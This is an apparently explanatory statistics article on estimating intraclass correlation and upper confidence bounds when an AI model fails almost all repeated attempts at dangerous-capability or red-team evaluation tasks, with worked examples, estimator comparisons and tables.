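# Estimating intraclass correlation when almost every AI evaluation attempt fails

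## What is within-task correlation, and why does it matter when a model keeps failing?

Evaluators measure what an AI model can do by scoring its attempts at a set of tasks as successes or failures. Because a language model can produce a different answer each time, they often let it try each task several times. Attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. A model that has solved a programming problem once will probably solve it again, and a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail the same problem ten times out of ten. The intraclass correlation (ICC, written ρ) measures this similarity. Survey researchers and medical trialists also use it for people who share a household, a village or a doctor's practice. ρ is 0 when two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 when the model solves each task either every time or never.

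The correlation matters a great deal when the model fails almost every attempt. Evaluators treat these results as evidence that a model lacks some dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a computer network, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many independent observations the failures amount to. Suppose a model fails all 200 attempts in an evaluation with 20 tasks and 10 attempts at each. How high could its success rate on tasks of this kind still be?

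### How differences between tasks produce correlation

Let p_i be the chance that one attempt at task i succeeds, for a fixed model, grader and scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools). Let p, the overall success rate, be the average of p_i over the population of tasks from which the evaluator drew the 20. Claims about a capability usually concern p.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a small example with two tasks. An evaluator picks the first task with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. The model succeeds with probability 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, so its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

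If the model tries the chosen task twice, both attempts succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.19. If the first attempt succeeds, the second succeeds with probability 0.19/0.35 = 0.54, well above the 0.35 for a single attempt. The model remembers nothing from the first attempt, so the probability rises only because the first success makes it more likely that the evaluator picked the easier task.

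In general, two attempts at a randomly chosen task have a covariance equal to the variance of p_i, and a single attempt has variance p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p))

In the two-task example this is 0.0675/0.2275, or about 0.30. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task share only p_i. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, a paper on clustered data, makes the same assumption to show that the pairwise correlation and the ratio of variances are the same quantity. Leftover files from an earlier attempt could violate this assumption. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) treat repeated answers from a language model as a survey cluster and report that the dependence remaining within a problem was near zero in the released logs they measured.

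The repeat-success probability, the chance that a second attempt succeeds given that the first one did, follows in two lines:

P(second succeeds | first succeeded) = E[p_i²] / p = (Var(p_i) + p²) / p

= (ρp(1 − p) + p²) / p = p + ρ(1 − p)

When successes are rare, p is close to zero, so the repeat-success probability is nearly equal to ρ. This makes ρ easier to interpret, because a variance ratio means little to most people, but someone who knows the tasks may well have a view on whether a model that succeeded once would succeed again.

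Within-task correlation makes a run of failures more likely at the same overall success rate. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, and its success rate across the pool is 1%. If every task has p_i = 0.01, then ρ = 0 and all 200 attempts fail with probability 0.99^200, about 13%. If 5% of the pool has p_i = 0.2 and the model can't solve the rest, ρ is 0.19 and the chance of 200 failures is 40%. If the model always solves 1% of the pool and never solves the rest, ρ = 1 and the chance is 82%.

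Bay and Yearick prove the general rule behind these numbers. The chance of failing a task n times, (1 − p_i)^n, is a convex function of the task's success rate p_i, so its average over tasks with unequal success rates always exceeds its value at the mean success rate. Correlation therefore makes a run with no successes more likely at any given mean success rate, and so weaker evidence that the rate is low.

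### How much 200 failures rule out

The usual summary of such a run is an upper confidence limit on p. With N independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%. Solving for it gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the exact form as the zero-success case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard exact limit for a proportion.

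For 200 independent attempts the bound is 1.5%. If the ten attempts at each task always all succeed or all fail, the evaluator has only 20 independent observations, and the bound is 13.9%. (The rule of three gives 15% here because it is rougher for small N.) The same data can therefore support a claim of "below 1.5%" or one more than nine times weaker, depending on ρ, which the evaluator has not measured. No value of ρ can push the bound above 13.9%. This uncertainty affects only claims about a population of tasks. For the average success rate over these 20 tasks, 1.5% is a valid bound whatever the value of ρ.

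Between the two extremes, the standard tool is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of attempts per task. It is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the observed success rate. Bay and Yearick's proof takes a few lines: each of the n attempts contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of successes, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p), and the sum is np(1 − p) times the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. At ρ = 0.1 the design effect for ten attempts is 1.9, so 200 attempts carry about as much information on the success rate as 105 independent ones.

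Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) analysed diabetes patients in 430 British general practices with a median of 241 patients each. It estimated ρ at 0.026 for whether a patient's blood-sugar marker exceeded 7.5%. A trial that enrolled 241 patients per practice would still have a design effect of about 7.2.

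Extra attempts also have a limited benefit, because the effective number of attempts per task approaches 1/ρ as n grows and never exceeds it. Bay and Yearick work this out for ρ = 0.1, where the limit is ten. The tenth attempt at a task adds about a quarter as much information as an independent one, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth as much. At that correlation, 20 tasks can't provide more than 200 effective attempts, even if the evaluator runs each task ten thousand times.

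Evaluators need to be careful about which ICC they use in these formulas. Martin and colleagues warn that common software for logistic random-effects models reports a latent-scale ICC, which describes an unobserved continuous variable behind the yes-or-no outcome. The design effect should instead use the correlation between the outcomes themselves. Converting the latent-scale ICC to that correlation requires the overall rate of the outcome, which an evaluator with 200 failures is still trying to estimate.

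The design effect describes a variance, whereas a bound after zero successes needs the probability that nothing succeeds. That probability depends on the whole mixing distribution, meaning the distribution of p_i over the population of tasks. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes at a task then follows the beta-binomial model, with

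p = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

All n attempts at a task fail with probability

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

For any assumed ρ, raising this to the 20th power (because there are 20 tasks) and setting the result equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p. The table compares that bound with the cruder one from substituting the effective sample size for N in 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

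| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 22 | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The two methods agree at the ends of the range and differ by almost three percentage points in the middle. The beta shape is also an assumption. In the earlier population, where one task in twenty had p_i = 0.2, the probability that all 200 attempts failed was 40%, while a beta distribution with the same p and ρ gives 33%. So even knowing ρ exactly would leave some uncertainty about the bound, though far less than not knowing it does.

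### What recent work assumes about the attempts

Much of the statistical work on negative findings assumes independent trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result should shift belief towards safety when testers try to provoke harmful outputs. A "success" in this setting is a harmful response. Her main theorems assume approximately independent trials. Under that assumption, zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts give an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs.

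Kaur points out that benchmark authors write many prompts from a modest number of templates, so responses within a template family correlate, and she corrects for this with the design effect. She calls the effective-sample-size shortcut a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial interval or another method that models the dependence directly. Her reporting template also has a line for ρ, which evaluators should fill with a value "estimated from the run, or an upper bound". If the run has no successes, ρ can't be estimated from it, and the only upper bound that needs no further argument is 1.

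Published evaluation results can omit the information needed to estimate within-task correlation. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 describes 328 test prompts with five sampled responses each, or 1,640 responses. It reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four prompts, but not how many such responses there were, so a reader cannot calculate the rate per response. The card also says that on one of the four prompts, the model was disrupted in about half of its sampled responses. One prompt is too few for an estimate, but a repeat rate near one half is much higher than the 1.2% of prompts that Anthropic flagged.

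*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses a one-sided test of whether the true success rate lies below a safety threshold, given k successes in n independent trials. The paper derives exact tests and a sequential procedure that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It also finds that several widely cited negative results rest on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. Where an evaluator reached the trial count by repeating the same tasks, positive correlation between attempts at the same task would make the shortfall larger for any claim about tasks in general.

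Milletarì and Kundu build the task level into the model from the start. They treat an evaluation as two draws, first a task from a population and then attempts at that task, and split the variance of the observed success rate accordingly. With K tasks and n attempts at each, it is

(Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/n) / K

More attempts per task shrink only the within-task part of the variance. The between-task part falls only when the evaluator adds tasks. The design effect expresses the same limit in another form. In one simulation, 20 tasks had success probabilities drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and each task was attempted 20 times. The standard error was 0.073 when the calculation accounted for the task structure, but 0.025 when it treated all 400 outcomes as independent. The first is 2.9 times the second. This is close to the ratio the design effect predicts. A uniform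 distribution is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the intraclass correlation ρ is 1/3 and the design effect is 7.3, which gives a ratio of about 2.7.

That simulation had a success rate near one half and a lot of visible variation between tasks. With 200 failures, every task has an observed success rate of zero, so the estimated variances between and within tasks are both zero, and the formula returns a standard error of zero. For a single task with no successes, Milletarì and Kundu caution that an estimated standard error of zero does not establish that the true probability of success is zero.

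## What do the standard estimators return with zero, one or two successes?

The standard estimators of ρ divide some estimate of Var(p_i) by some estimate of p(1 − p). If all 200 attempts fail, both estimates are zero and the ratio, 0/0, is undefined. With one or two successes the ratio is defined, but its value depends almost entirely on whether two successes fell on the same task.

The R package *ICCbin* (Hossain and Chakraborty, 2019) offers sixteen estimators of intraclass correlation for yes-or-no data. Most are variations on a few ideas, and two of the best known can be calculated by hand.

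### Two estimators worked by hand

Let x_i be the number of successes in the n attempts at task i, and p̂ the observed success rate over all N attempts. The analysis-of-variance (ANOVA) estimator uses two mean squares, one between tasks and one within them:

MSB = n × Σ(x_i/n − p̂)² / (K − 1)

MSW = Σ x_i(1 − x_i/n) / (K(n − 1))

ρ_ANOVA = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (n − 1)MSW)

MSB is large when tasks have very different success rates, and MSW is large when attempts at the same task have different outcomes. *The dilemma of negative analysis of variance estimators of intraclass correlation* (Wang, Yandell and Rutledge, 1992) gives the expected values of both. For success/failure data, the expected value of MSB is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the variance of a single attempt multiplied by the design effect, and the expected value of MSW is p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Setting the observed MSB and MSW equal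 to these expected values and solving for ρ gives the estimator.

Statisticians first devised this method for continuous measurements such as height, but it also suits binary outcomes. *Sibling Models, Categorical Outcomes, and the Intra-Class Correlation* (2020) argues that a linear random-effects model, the kind that underlies ANOVA, is preferable to a logit or probit model for such outcomes because its ICC doesn't depend on an assumed distribution.

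The Fleiss–Cuzick estimator needs only the within-task mean square:

ρ_FC = 1 − MSW / (p̂(1 − p̂))

If attempts at the same task differ as much as attempts from across the whole evaluation, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate is close to 0. If attempts at the same task never differ, MSW is 0 and the estimate is 1.

In the running example, K = 20, n = 10 and N = 200. Suppose one attempt succeeds, so p̂ = 0.005. The between-task sum of squares is 1/10 − 1/200 = 0.095, and dividing by 19 gives MSB = 0.005. The within-task sum is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and dividing by 180 gives MSW = 0.005. The ANOVA estimate is therefore exactly 0. The same is true for any K and n, because with a single success both mean squares equal 1/N. The Fleiss–Cuzick estimate is 1 − 0.005/(0.005 × 0.995) = −1/199.

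| Result of the 200 attempts | MSB | MSW | ANOVA estimate | Fleiss–Cuzick estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successes | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| One success | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Two successes at one task | 0.0200 | 0.0089 | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| Two successes at different tasks | 0.0095 | 0.0100 | −0.005 | −0.010 |

These values are the same whether the true ρ is 0.02 or 0.9. With two successes on different tasks, moving one to the same task as the other raises the estimate from slightly below zero to about 0.1, which would raise the design effect from roughly 1 to 2.

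### Why repeat successes decide the answer

A little algebra shows what both formulas measure when every task has the same number of attempts. Take each successful attempt in turn and find the share of the other n − 1 attempts at that task that also succeeded. The average of these shares is

r = Σ x_i(x_i − 1) / ((n − 1) Σ x_i)

The natural estimate of the repeat-success probability, p + ρ(1 − p), is r. Solving for ρ and replacing the true values with r and p̂ gives the Fleiss–Cuzick estimator, (r − p̂)/(1 − p̂). The ANOVA estimator has the same form, (r − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average success rate on the other tasks.

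If no task has more than one success, r is 0 and neither estimator can be positive. If one task has all x successes, b is 0 and the ANOVA estimate equals r, which is (x − 1)/(n − 1). Two successes in ten attempts give 0.11, three give 0.22, and ten give 1. So the number of successes on that one task can put the estimate almost anywhere from 0 to 1, even though the other 19 tasks have only failures.

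The Pearson-type estimators in *ICCbin* apply the ordinary correlation formula to all pairs of attempts at the same task. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) fit a model for the average success rate and then estimate the correlation from products of the residuals. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* describes the usual "exchangeable" version, in which every pair within a cluster (here, a task) has the same correlation. With equal numbers of attempts per task, both approaches reduce to Fleiss–Cuzick, apart from small-sample corrections in some GEE software, so they fail in the same way when no attempt succeeds.

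*A method to estimate intra-cluster correlation for clustered categorical data* (Chakraborty, Solomon and Anstrom, 2021) describes a resampling estimator that compares how often pairs of outcomes agree within clusters and between them. Its denominator is 4p̂(1 − p̂), so it also gives 0/0 when all 200 attempts fail. It gives 0 with one success, 0.112 with two successes on the same task, and −0.005 with two successes on different tasks.

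### How often the data contain a repeat success

These cases matter because they are common at the success rates that evaluators want to rule out. The table shows the probability of each result in the running example when p = 1%, computed from the beta-binomial model (the row for ρ = 0 is the ordinary binomial).

| True ρ | No successes | One success | Two at one task | Two at different tasks | Three or more |
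|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 27.1% | 1.2% | 26.0% | 32.3% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 24.7% | 7.2% | 11.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 26.6% |

At ρ = 0.1, 49% of runs have at most one success. Among runs with exactly two successes, 38% have both on the same task, so evaluators would report 0.11 for those runs and a value just below zero for the other 62%. Only 35% of all runs contain a task that the model solved more than once. In the other 65%, the ANOVA estimate is undefined, zero or negative.

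A stronger correlation is not easier to detect. At ρ = 0.5, more than half of all runs have no successes. When a run has exactly two successes, both are on the same task 84% of the time, but even then the estimate is only 0.11, far below the true value.

### What happens to fitted models

Fitting a model doesn't require dividing by an observed success rate, so it may seem to avoid this difficulty. For the beta-binomial model, maximum likelihood chooses the values of p and ρ that make the observed data most probable.

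When all 200 attempts fail, the best fit is p = 0, which gives the data probability 1 whatever the value of ρ. The likelihood is therefore flat in ρ, the parameter the evaluator wanted to estimate. The model avoids the undefined ratio, but every value of ρ fits equally well.

With one success, the likelihood is highest at ρ = 0. If success rates differed between tasks, repeated successes on the same task would be more likely, and there were none. This doesn't depend on the beta shape. A direct check of the likelihood shows that no mixing distribution fits one success in 200 better than a 0.5% success rate for every task. Two successes on different tasks also give an estimate of 0. Two on the same task give about 0.2, almost twice the ANOVA estimate from the same 200 outcomes.

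The random-intercept logistic model gives each task its own log-odds of success, equal to a common intercept plus a normally distributed deviation with variance σ². If all 200 attempts fail, the fit keeps improving as the intercept falls toward minus infinity, which corresponds to a success probability of zero, so the likelihood has no maximum. Software stops when the improvement falls below some tolerance, and the variance it reports depends on the starting values and the tolerance. With one success, or two at different tasks, the variance estimate is zero, its lower limit, for the same reason as in the beta-binomial model.

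Users then have to convert σ² into an ICC, and the choice of conversion matters a lot here. Most software reports the latent-scale ICC. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion for sample size calculations*, a study of malaria trials, gives its formula as σ²/(σ² + π²/3). If a fit to 200 failures stops with σ² = 1, the latent-scale ICC is 0.23.

The documentation for *iccbin*, an R function separate from the package of almost the same name, describes two ways to obtain the correlation between the outcomes themselves. One simulates data from the fitted model, and the other approximates the model by a straight line around the typical task. If the typical task has success probability q, the straight-line version gives

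ρ ≈ σ²q(1 − q) / (1 + σ²q(1 − q))

As the intercept falls towards minus infinity, q goes to 0, and so does this estimate. So the same fit to the same failures gives 0.23 on the latent scale and almost 0 on the proportion scale, and the data support neither. This gap also appears in ordinary medical data. Martin and colleagues found that ICCs for clinical events among their diabetes patients were much larger on the latent scale than on the proportion scale.

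Failed fits also happen in practice. *A cluster feasibility trial to explore the uptake and use of e-cigarettes*, which recruited smokers at homeless centres in Great Britain, planned to estimate the ICC from a logistic mixed model. The model did not converge on their sample, so the researchers used the Fleiss–Cuzick estimator instead and reported an ICC of 0.0157. The switch was reasonable, and an evaluator with a handful of successes could do the same, but after 200 failures and no successes the Fleiss–Cuzick estimator gives 0/0.

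Gabler and Ganninger (2012), in *How to estimate the intra-cluster correlation coefficient strictly positively?*, adjust the likelihood so that the estimate is always above zero, and compare the result with ANOVA on normal and beta-binomial data. If every attempt fails, the likelihood is flat in ρ, so any positive estimate must come from the adjustment, which works much like a Bayesian prior.

### Why averaging the surviving estimates gives biased answers

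An evaluator might average ICC estimates from many runs to reduce the noise, but the average depends on how she handles negative estimates. Wang and colleagues studied two common practices in genetics, where researchers use the ICC to estimate heritability. Some researchers set negative estimates to zero because heritability can't be negative, and others leave them unreported. Both practices remove part of the lower tail of the estimator's distribution, which raises the average.

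Wang and colleagues calculated the bias for normally distributed measurements. With 20 families of five members and a true ρ of 0.025, the plain ANOVA estimator was about 3% too low on average. Setting negative estimates to zero made the average 74% too high, and dropping them made it 190% too high. At a true ρ of 0.1, setting them to zero made it about 2% too high and dropping them about 19%. Setting negatives to zero does reduce the mean squared error of a single study's estimate, but the bias becomes a problem when someone pools published estimates, so the paper recommends reporting negative ones.

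The *ICCbin* package does not report estimates outside the range 0 to 1 and prints a warning instead. If an evaluator got two successes at different tasks, it would give no ANOVA estimate. Anyone collecting its estimates from many evaluations would miss those runs, although they are evidence of a low correlation.

Rare successes change the size of these biases. In the running example with p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the ANOVA estimator is defined in 75% of runs, and its average over those runs is about 0.06. That is about 40% too low, although the estimator is nearly unbiased for normal data. One reason is that a run with a single success, whose estimate is 0, counts as much in the average as a run where one task succeeded six times. Setting negative estimates to zero raises the average by less than 0.002, because with so few successes they are tiny. Keeping only the positive estimates distorts the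 average far more, raising it to about 0.13, and leaves only about 35% of runs.

When a run has exactly two successes, the only positive estimate ANOVA can give is 0.11. If an evaluator keeps only the positive estimates from such runs, their average will be 0.11 whether the true ρ is 0, 0.1 or 0.5.

Leaving out runs with no successes can add another bias when the evaluations differ in their correlation. At p = 1%, 13% of runs have no successes if ρ = 0, but 56% do if ρ = 0.5. Dropping these runs therefore removes more of the strongly correlated evaluations, and the rest make correlation look weaker than it is.

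When runs share the same p and ρ, it is better to sum the numerators and denominators of r separately across runs and divide once than to average the runs' estimates. Runs without successes add nothing to either sum, so leaving them out doesn't affect r, though they must still be counted in the overall success rate. With enough runs, the pooled ratio approaches the true repeat-success probability, which is 0.109 in this example.

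### What the simulation comparisons tested

Many simulation studies have compared estimators of the binary ICC, so they are a natural place to look for one that works when successes are rare. In *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data*, Ridout, Demétrio and Firth (1999) reviewed many of the proposed estimators and ran an extensive simulation. They identified several useful ones, including one that apparently had not been considered before for binary data. Estimators based on extended quasi-likelihood, a method for estimating how variable data are without specifying their full distribution, were substantially biased in some circumstances.

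*Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data using extended quasi-likelihood* (Lee, 2004) traces the weakness of extended quasi-likelihood to its origins in models with independent errors, and shows that a generalised version stays efficient when errors are correlated. A more efficient estimator can use information that a poor one wastes, but it can't help when all 200 attempts fail, because even the full beta-binomial likelihood is then flat.

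More recent simulations have also used common outcomes. Adam, Twabi and Manda (2021), in *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures*, tested multilevel logistic regression with 10 to 500 clusters of 5 to 250 people, simulating 1,000 datasets for each combination. The true latent-scale ICC was between 0.06 and 0.31. With an intercept of 0.5, a person with average characteristics in a typical cluster had about a 62% chance of success.

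ICC estimates in these simulations were generally unbiased with at least 10 clusters of at least 20. At the lowest true value, 0.057, the error was 0.034 with ten clusters of five and 0.003 with ten clusters of 20. The second figure is too small to be the typical error of a single estimate, so it probably describes the average over the 1,000 datasets, whereas an evaluator has only one. For negligible bias across the clustering measures they studied, Adam and colleagues recommend at least 300 clusters of at least 50 people, or 15,000 observations. Few evaluations of dangerous capabilities have close to 300 tasks, and even one of that size would differ greatly from the simulations if its success rate were 1%.

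Chakraborty and colleagues simulated outcomes with three or four categories, using 10, 30 or 50 clusters of 10 to 100 members, true correlations from 0.05 to 0.20, and 5,000 datasets for each combination. The resampling method estimated ρ well when both the number and the size of clusters were moderate to large. But the rarest category had a probability of 15%, 15 times the success rate in the running example. Even the smallest design, with 100 observations, would contain 15 such outcomes on average. At p = 1%, an evaluator would need 1,500 attempts to expect as many successes.

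These simulations couldn't have revealed the failure at zero successes, because datasets with zero successes almost never occurred in them. With the method Chakraborty and colleagues used to generate data, the chance that the 15% category is absent from their smallest dataset is about 3 in 100,000 at their strongest correlation. In the running example, with p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the chance of zero successes is 25%.

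The paper's theory has a similar gap. It states that the estimator is unbiased, with expected value ρ. But the estimator is a ratio with the observed success rate in its denominator, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The difference is small when the outcome is common. In the running example, where successes are rare, the true value is 0.1 but the estimator averages about 0.06 over the runs where it is defined. It is undefined in a quarter of runs.

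## How far do a few successes narrow the range of possible correlations?

Even when no single estimate of ρ is reliable, a run with a few successes rules out some values. Which values it rules out depends mostly on whether the successes fell on the same task. If every attempt fails, the data rule out no values.

### Why 200 failures fit every correlation

The probability that all n attempts at a randomly chosen task fail is the average of (1 − p_i)^n over the population of tasks. Call this average q_0. The evaluator draws the K tasks independently, so the likelihood of a run without successes is

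L = (E[(1 − p_i)^n])^K = q_0^K

L depends on the overall success rate p and the correlation ρ only through q_0. Many pairs of p and ρ give the same q_0, so we can't distinguish those pairs from 200 failures alone. The beta-binomial bounds worked out earlier, from p = 1.5% at ρ = 0 to p = 13.9% at ρ = 1, form a curve of such pairs. Everywhere on this curve, q_0 is 0.861 and the probability of 200 failures is 5%. On another curve, from p = 0.35% at ρ = 0 to p = 3.4% at ρ = 1, that probability is 50%.

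When all 200 attempts fail, a confidence interval for ρ must cover the full range, because any ρ makes that result almost certain if p is close enough to zero. A 95% interval has to contain the true ρ in at least 95% of runs, for every possible p. Suppose a method's interval leaves out 0.7 whenever all 200 attempts fail. If a model's true ρ is 0.7 and its success rate is 0.02%, about 99% of its runs contain only failures, and the interval misses the true value in all of them. The same argument applies to any other value of ρ.

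Outside knowledge about p would change this. If an evaluator knew that the success rate was at least 3%, 200 failures would be surprising under independence (0.97^200 is about 0.2%) but much less surprising if the successes were concentrated in a few tasks. In the beta-binomial model, she could then reject every ρ below about 0.24. However, an evaluator with that knowledge would have little reason to run the evaluation.

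### One success in ten attempts

Now suppose that one attempt succeeds, so the model has solved one task once in ten attempts and has never solved the other 19. When successes are rare, the number of tasks with any success mostly reflects p. We learn about ρ from how many of the ten attempts succeeded on a task that the model solved at least once. If ρ were high, we would expect many successes on such a task, so a single success is evidence against a high ρ.

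To see how strong this evidence is, take the beta-binomial model and let α go to zero with β fixed. The success rate then goes to zero and ρ goes to 1/(β + 1), so β = (1 − ρ)/ρ. Each factor in the formula for q_0 is 1 − α/(α + β + j), with j running from 0 to n − 1. For small α this gives

P(at least one success) ≈ α × (1/β + 1/(β + 1) + … + 1/(β + n − 1))

P(exactly one success) ≈ α × n/(β + n − 1)

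Dividing the second by the first removes α, and with it the unknown success rate:

P(exactly one | at least one) = [n/(β + n − 1)] / [1/β + 1/(β + 1) + … + 1/(β + n − 1)]

With n = 10, this probability is 100% in the limit ρ = 0, 71% at ρ = 0.1, 34% at ρ = 0.5 and 9% at ρ = 0.9. It falls to 5% at ρ = 0.95 (β = 0.052), so a test at the 5% level can't reject any correlation up to about 0.95. One success in 200 attempts narrows the range of possible correlations from 0–1 to about 0–0.95.

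One success in ten attempts suggests that the model's success rate on that task is well below one half, with an upper 95% limit of 39%. It is weaker evidence about ρ, which describes the whole population of tasks, because the evaluator has seen only one task that the model can solve at all. Even if the model reliably solves most of the tasks it can solve, an evaluator will sometimes come across an exception first.

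The limit of 0.95 also depends on the beta shape. Suppose that among tasks with at least one success in ten attempts, 95% are tasks the model always solves. The other 5% come from a very large pool of tasks on which it almost never succeeds, so they have one success each. Per 100 tasks with a success, the first group contributes 950 successes and the second contributes 5. The repeat-success probability, and therefore ρ, is about 950/955, or 0.995. The test doesn't reject this population either, because a task with at least one success still has exactly one 5% of the time.

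### What two, three and five successes add

When successes are rare, the success counts of solved tasks are independent draws from one distribution that depends only on ρ. The probability that three solved tasks have one success each is therefore the cube of the single-task probability above. At ρ = 0.5 this is 0.34³, or 4%, which is low enough to reject that value of ρ.

The table gives limits for ρ in the running example. The upper limit is the ρ at which the solved tasks would have a 5% probability of producing the observed number of successes or fewer, and the lower limit is the ρ at which they would have a 5% probability of producing the observed number or more. Each is a one-sided 95% limit, so together they form a 90% interval.

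| Successes among the 200 attempts | Lower limit for ρ | Upper limit for ρ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.95 |
| Two at one task | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Two at different tasks | 0 | 0.71 |
| Three at one task | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Three at different tasks | 0 | 0.45 |
| Five at one task | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Five over four tasks (2, 1, 1, 1) | 0.003 | 0.47 |
| Five at different tasks | 0 | 0.22 |

Further successes at the same task slowly raise the lower limit on the intraclass correlation but never reduce the upper limit. With five successes in ten attempts at one task, the range is still 0.19 to 0.98, which corresponds to a design effect between 2.7 and 9.8.

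Single successes at different tasks are more informative about the upper end of the range. Five of them bring ρ below 0.22 and the design effect below 3, which is the more useful result for an evaluator worried that her 200 attempts carry only as much information as 20 independent ones. But with five such successes, the model has shown some ability on a quarter of the tasks, so she can no longer describe the outcome as almost complete failure.

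The rare-success limit makes these figures slightly wrong when p isn't tiny. At p = 2.5%, the upper limit for five successes at different tasks would be 0.18, so the table's figure is too high and keeps some correlations that should be excluded. The lower limits are also too high, because the rare-success limit leaves out the chance that independent successes fall on the same task. For two successes among the 200 attempts, that chance is 9/199, or 4.5%. Two successes at one task therefore only barely reject independence, and at p = 1% the lower limit is about 0.001 rather than 0.01.

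### Exact intervals and where the all-failure result belongs

The table simplifies the problem by including only solved tasks. A more general method accounts explicitly for the unknown success rate, p. It ranks every possible dataset by how strongly it points to a high correlation, for example by its estimate of ρ. Then, for each candidate ρ, it finds the probability of a dataset ranked as low as the observed one or lower, using whichever p makes that probability largest. The upper limit is the highest ρ for which this probability is above 5%. Statisticians call this a profile limit. Because it uses the least favourable p, the true ρ falls at or below it at least 95% of the time.

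Shan (2021), in *Conservative confidence intervals for the intraclass correlation coefficient for clustered binary data*, builds intervals of this kind. Calculating the probabilities exactly takes too much computation, so he estimates them by importance sampling, which simulates datasets from a convenient distribution and reweights them. He ranks the datasets using the limits of four existing large-sample intervals. He replaces those intervals because they often have poor coverage when the sample is small or medium, or when the correlation or the success rate is close to the edge of its range. A 20-task evaluation in which the model almost always fails has both a small sample and a success rate close to zero.

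Such a method needs a rule for ranking the dataset with no successes, for which the estimates are 0/0. Suppose that dataset ranks lowest, as the strongest sign of a low correlation. As p goes to zero, its probability approaches 1 for every ρ, so the probability of "this dataset or a lower one" also approaches 1. The upper limit is then 1 for every dataset, even one with dozens of successes. The all-failure dataset has to rank highest to give a useful upper limit and lowest to give a useful lower limit.

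With that rule, the upper limit after one success in 200 attempts is about 0.85 instead of 0.95. It is lower only because runs with no successes always get an upper limit of 1, which can't be wrong, so the method can be wrong more often in the other runs and still be right 95% of the time overall. If the true ρ were just above 0.85 and successes were extremely rare, about 13% of the runs with any success would have exactly one, and the interval would miss the true value in each of them. An evaluator who has seen a success and wants a limit that is right in 95% of runs with any success should use 0.95.

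### Why large-sample intervals are far too narrow

*How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends reporting a confidence interval with every estimate of the ICC, and warns that the estimate is often very imprecise when there are few clusters. Hossain and Chakraborty's package computes five types of interval, including a modified Wald interval that its manual credits to Zou and Donner (2004), *Confidence Interval Estimation of the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Binary Outcome Data*. A basic Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, and it assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed.

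The trouble shows up in a short calculation. Ten attempts at a task form 45 pairs, so the running example has 900 pairs of attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent, each pair contributes a product of two deviations from p, with variance p²(1 − p)². The estimator averages these products and divides by p(1 − p), so the success rate cancels and the standard error is

1/√900 = 0.033

After one success, the ANOVA estimate is 0, and the one-sided 95% Wald upper limit is 0 + 1.645 × 0.033, or 0.055. The calculation for a single solved task gave 0.95.

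The formula gives the same standard error whether the model succeeds half the time or one time in a hundred. With independent attempts and p = 50%, about 225 of the 900 pairs would be double successes, and the normal approximation would work well. With p = 1%, the expected number is 0.09. The estimator then depends on an event that usually doesn't happen, and the normal approximation describes the estimator's distribution poorly.

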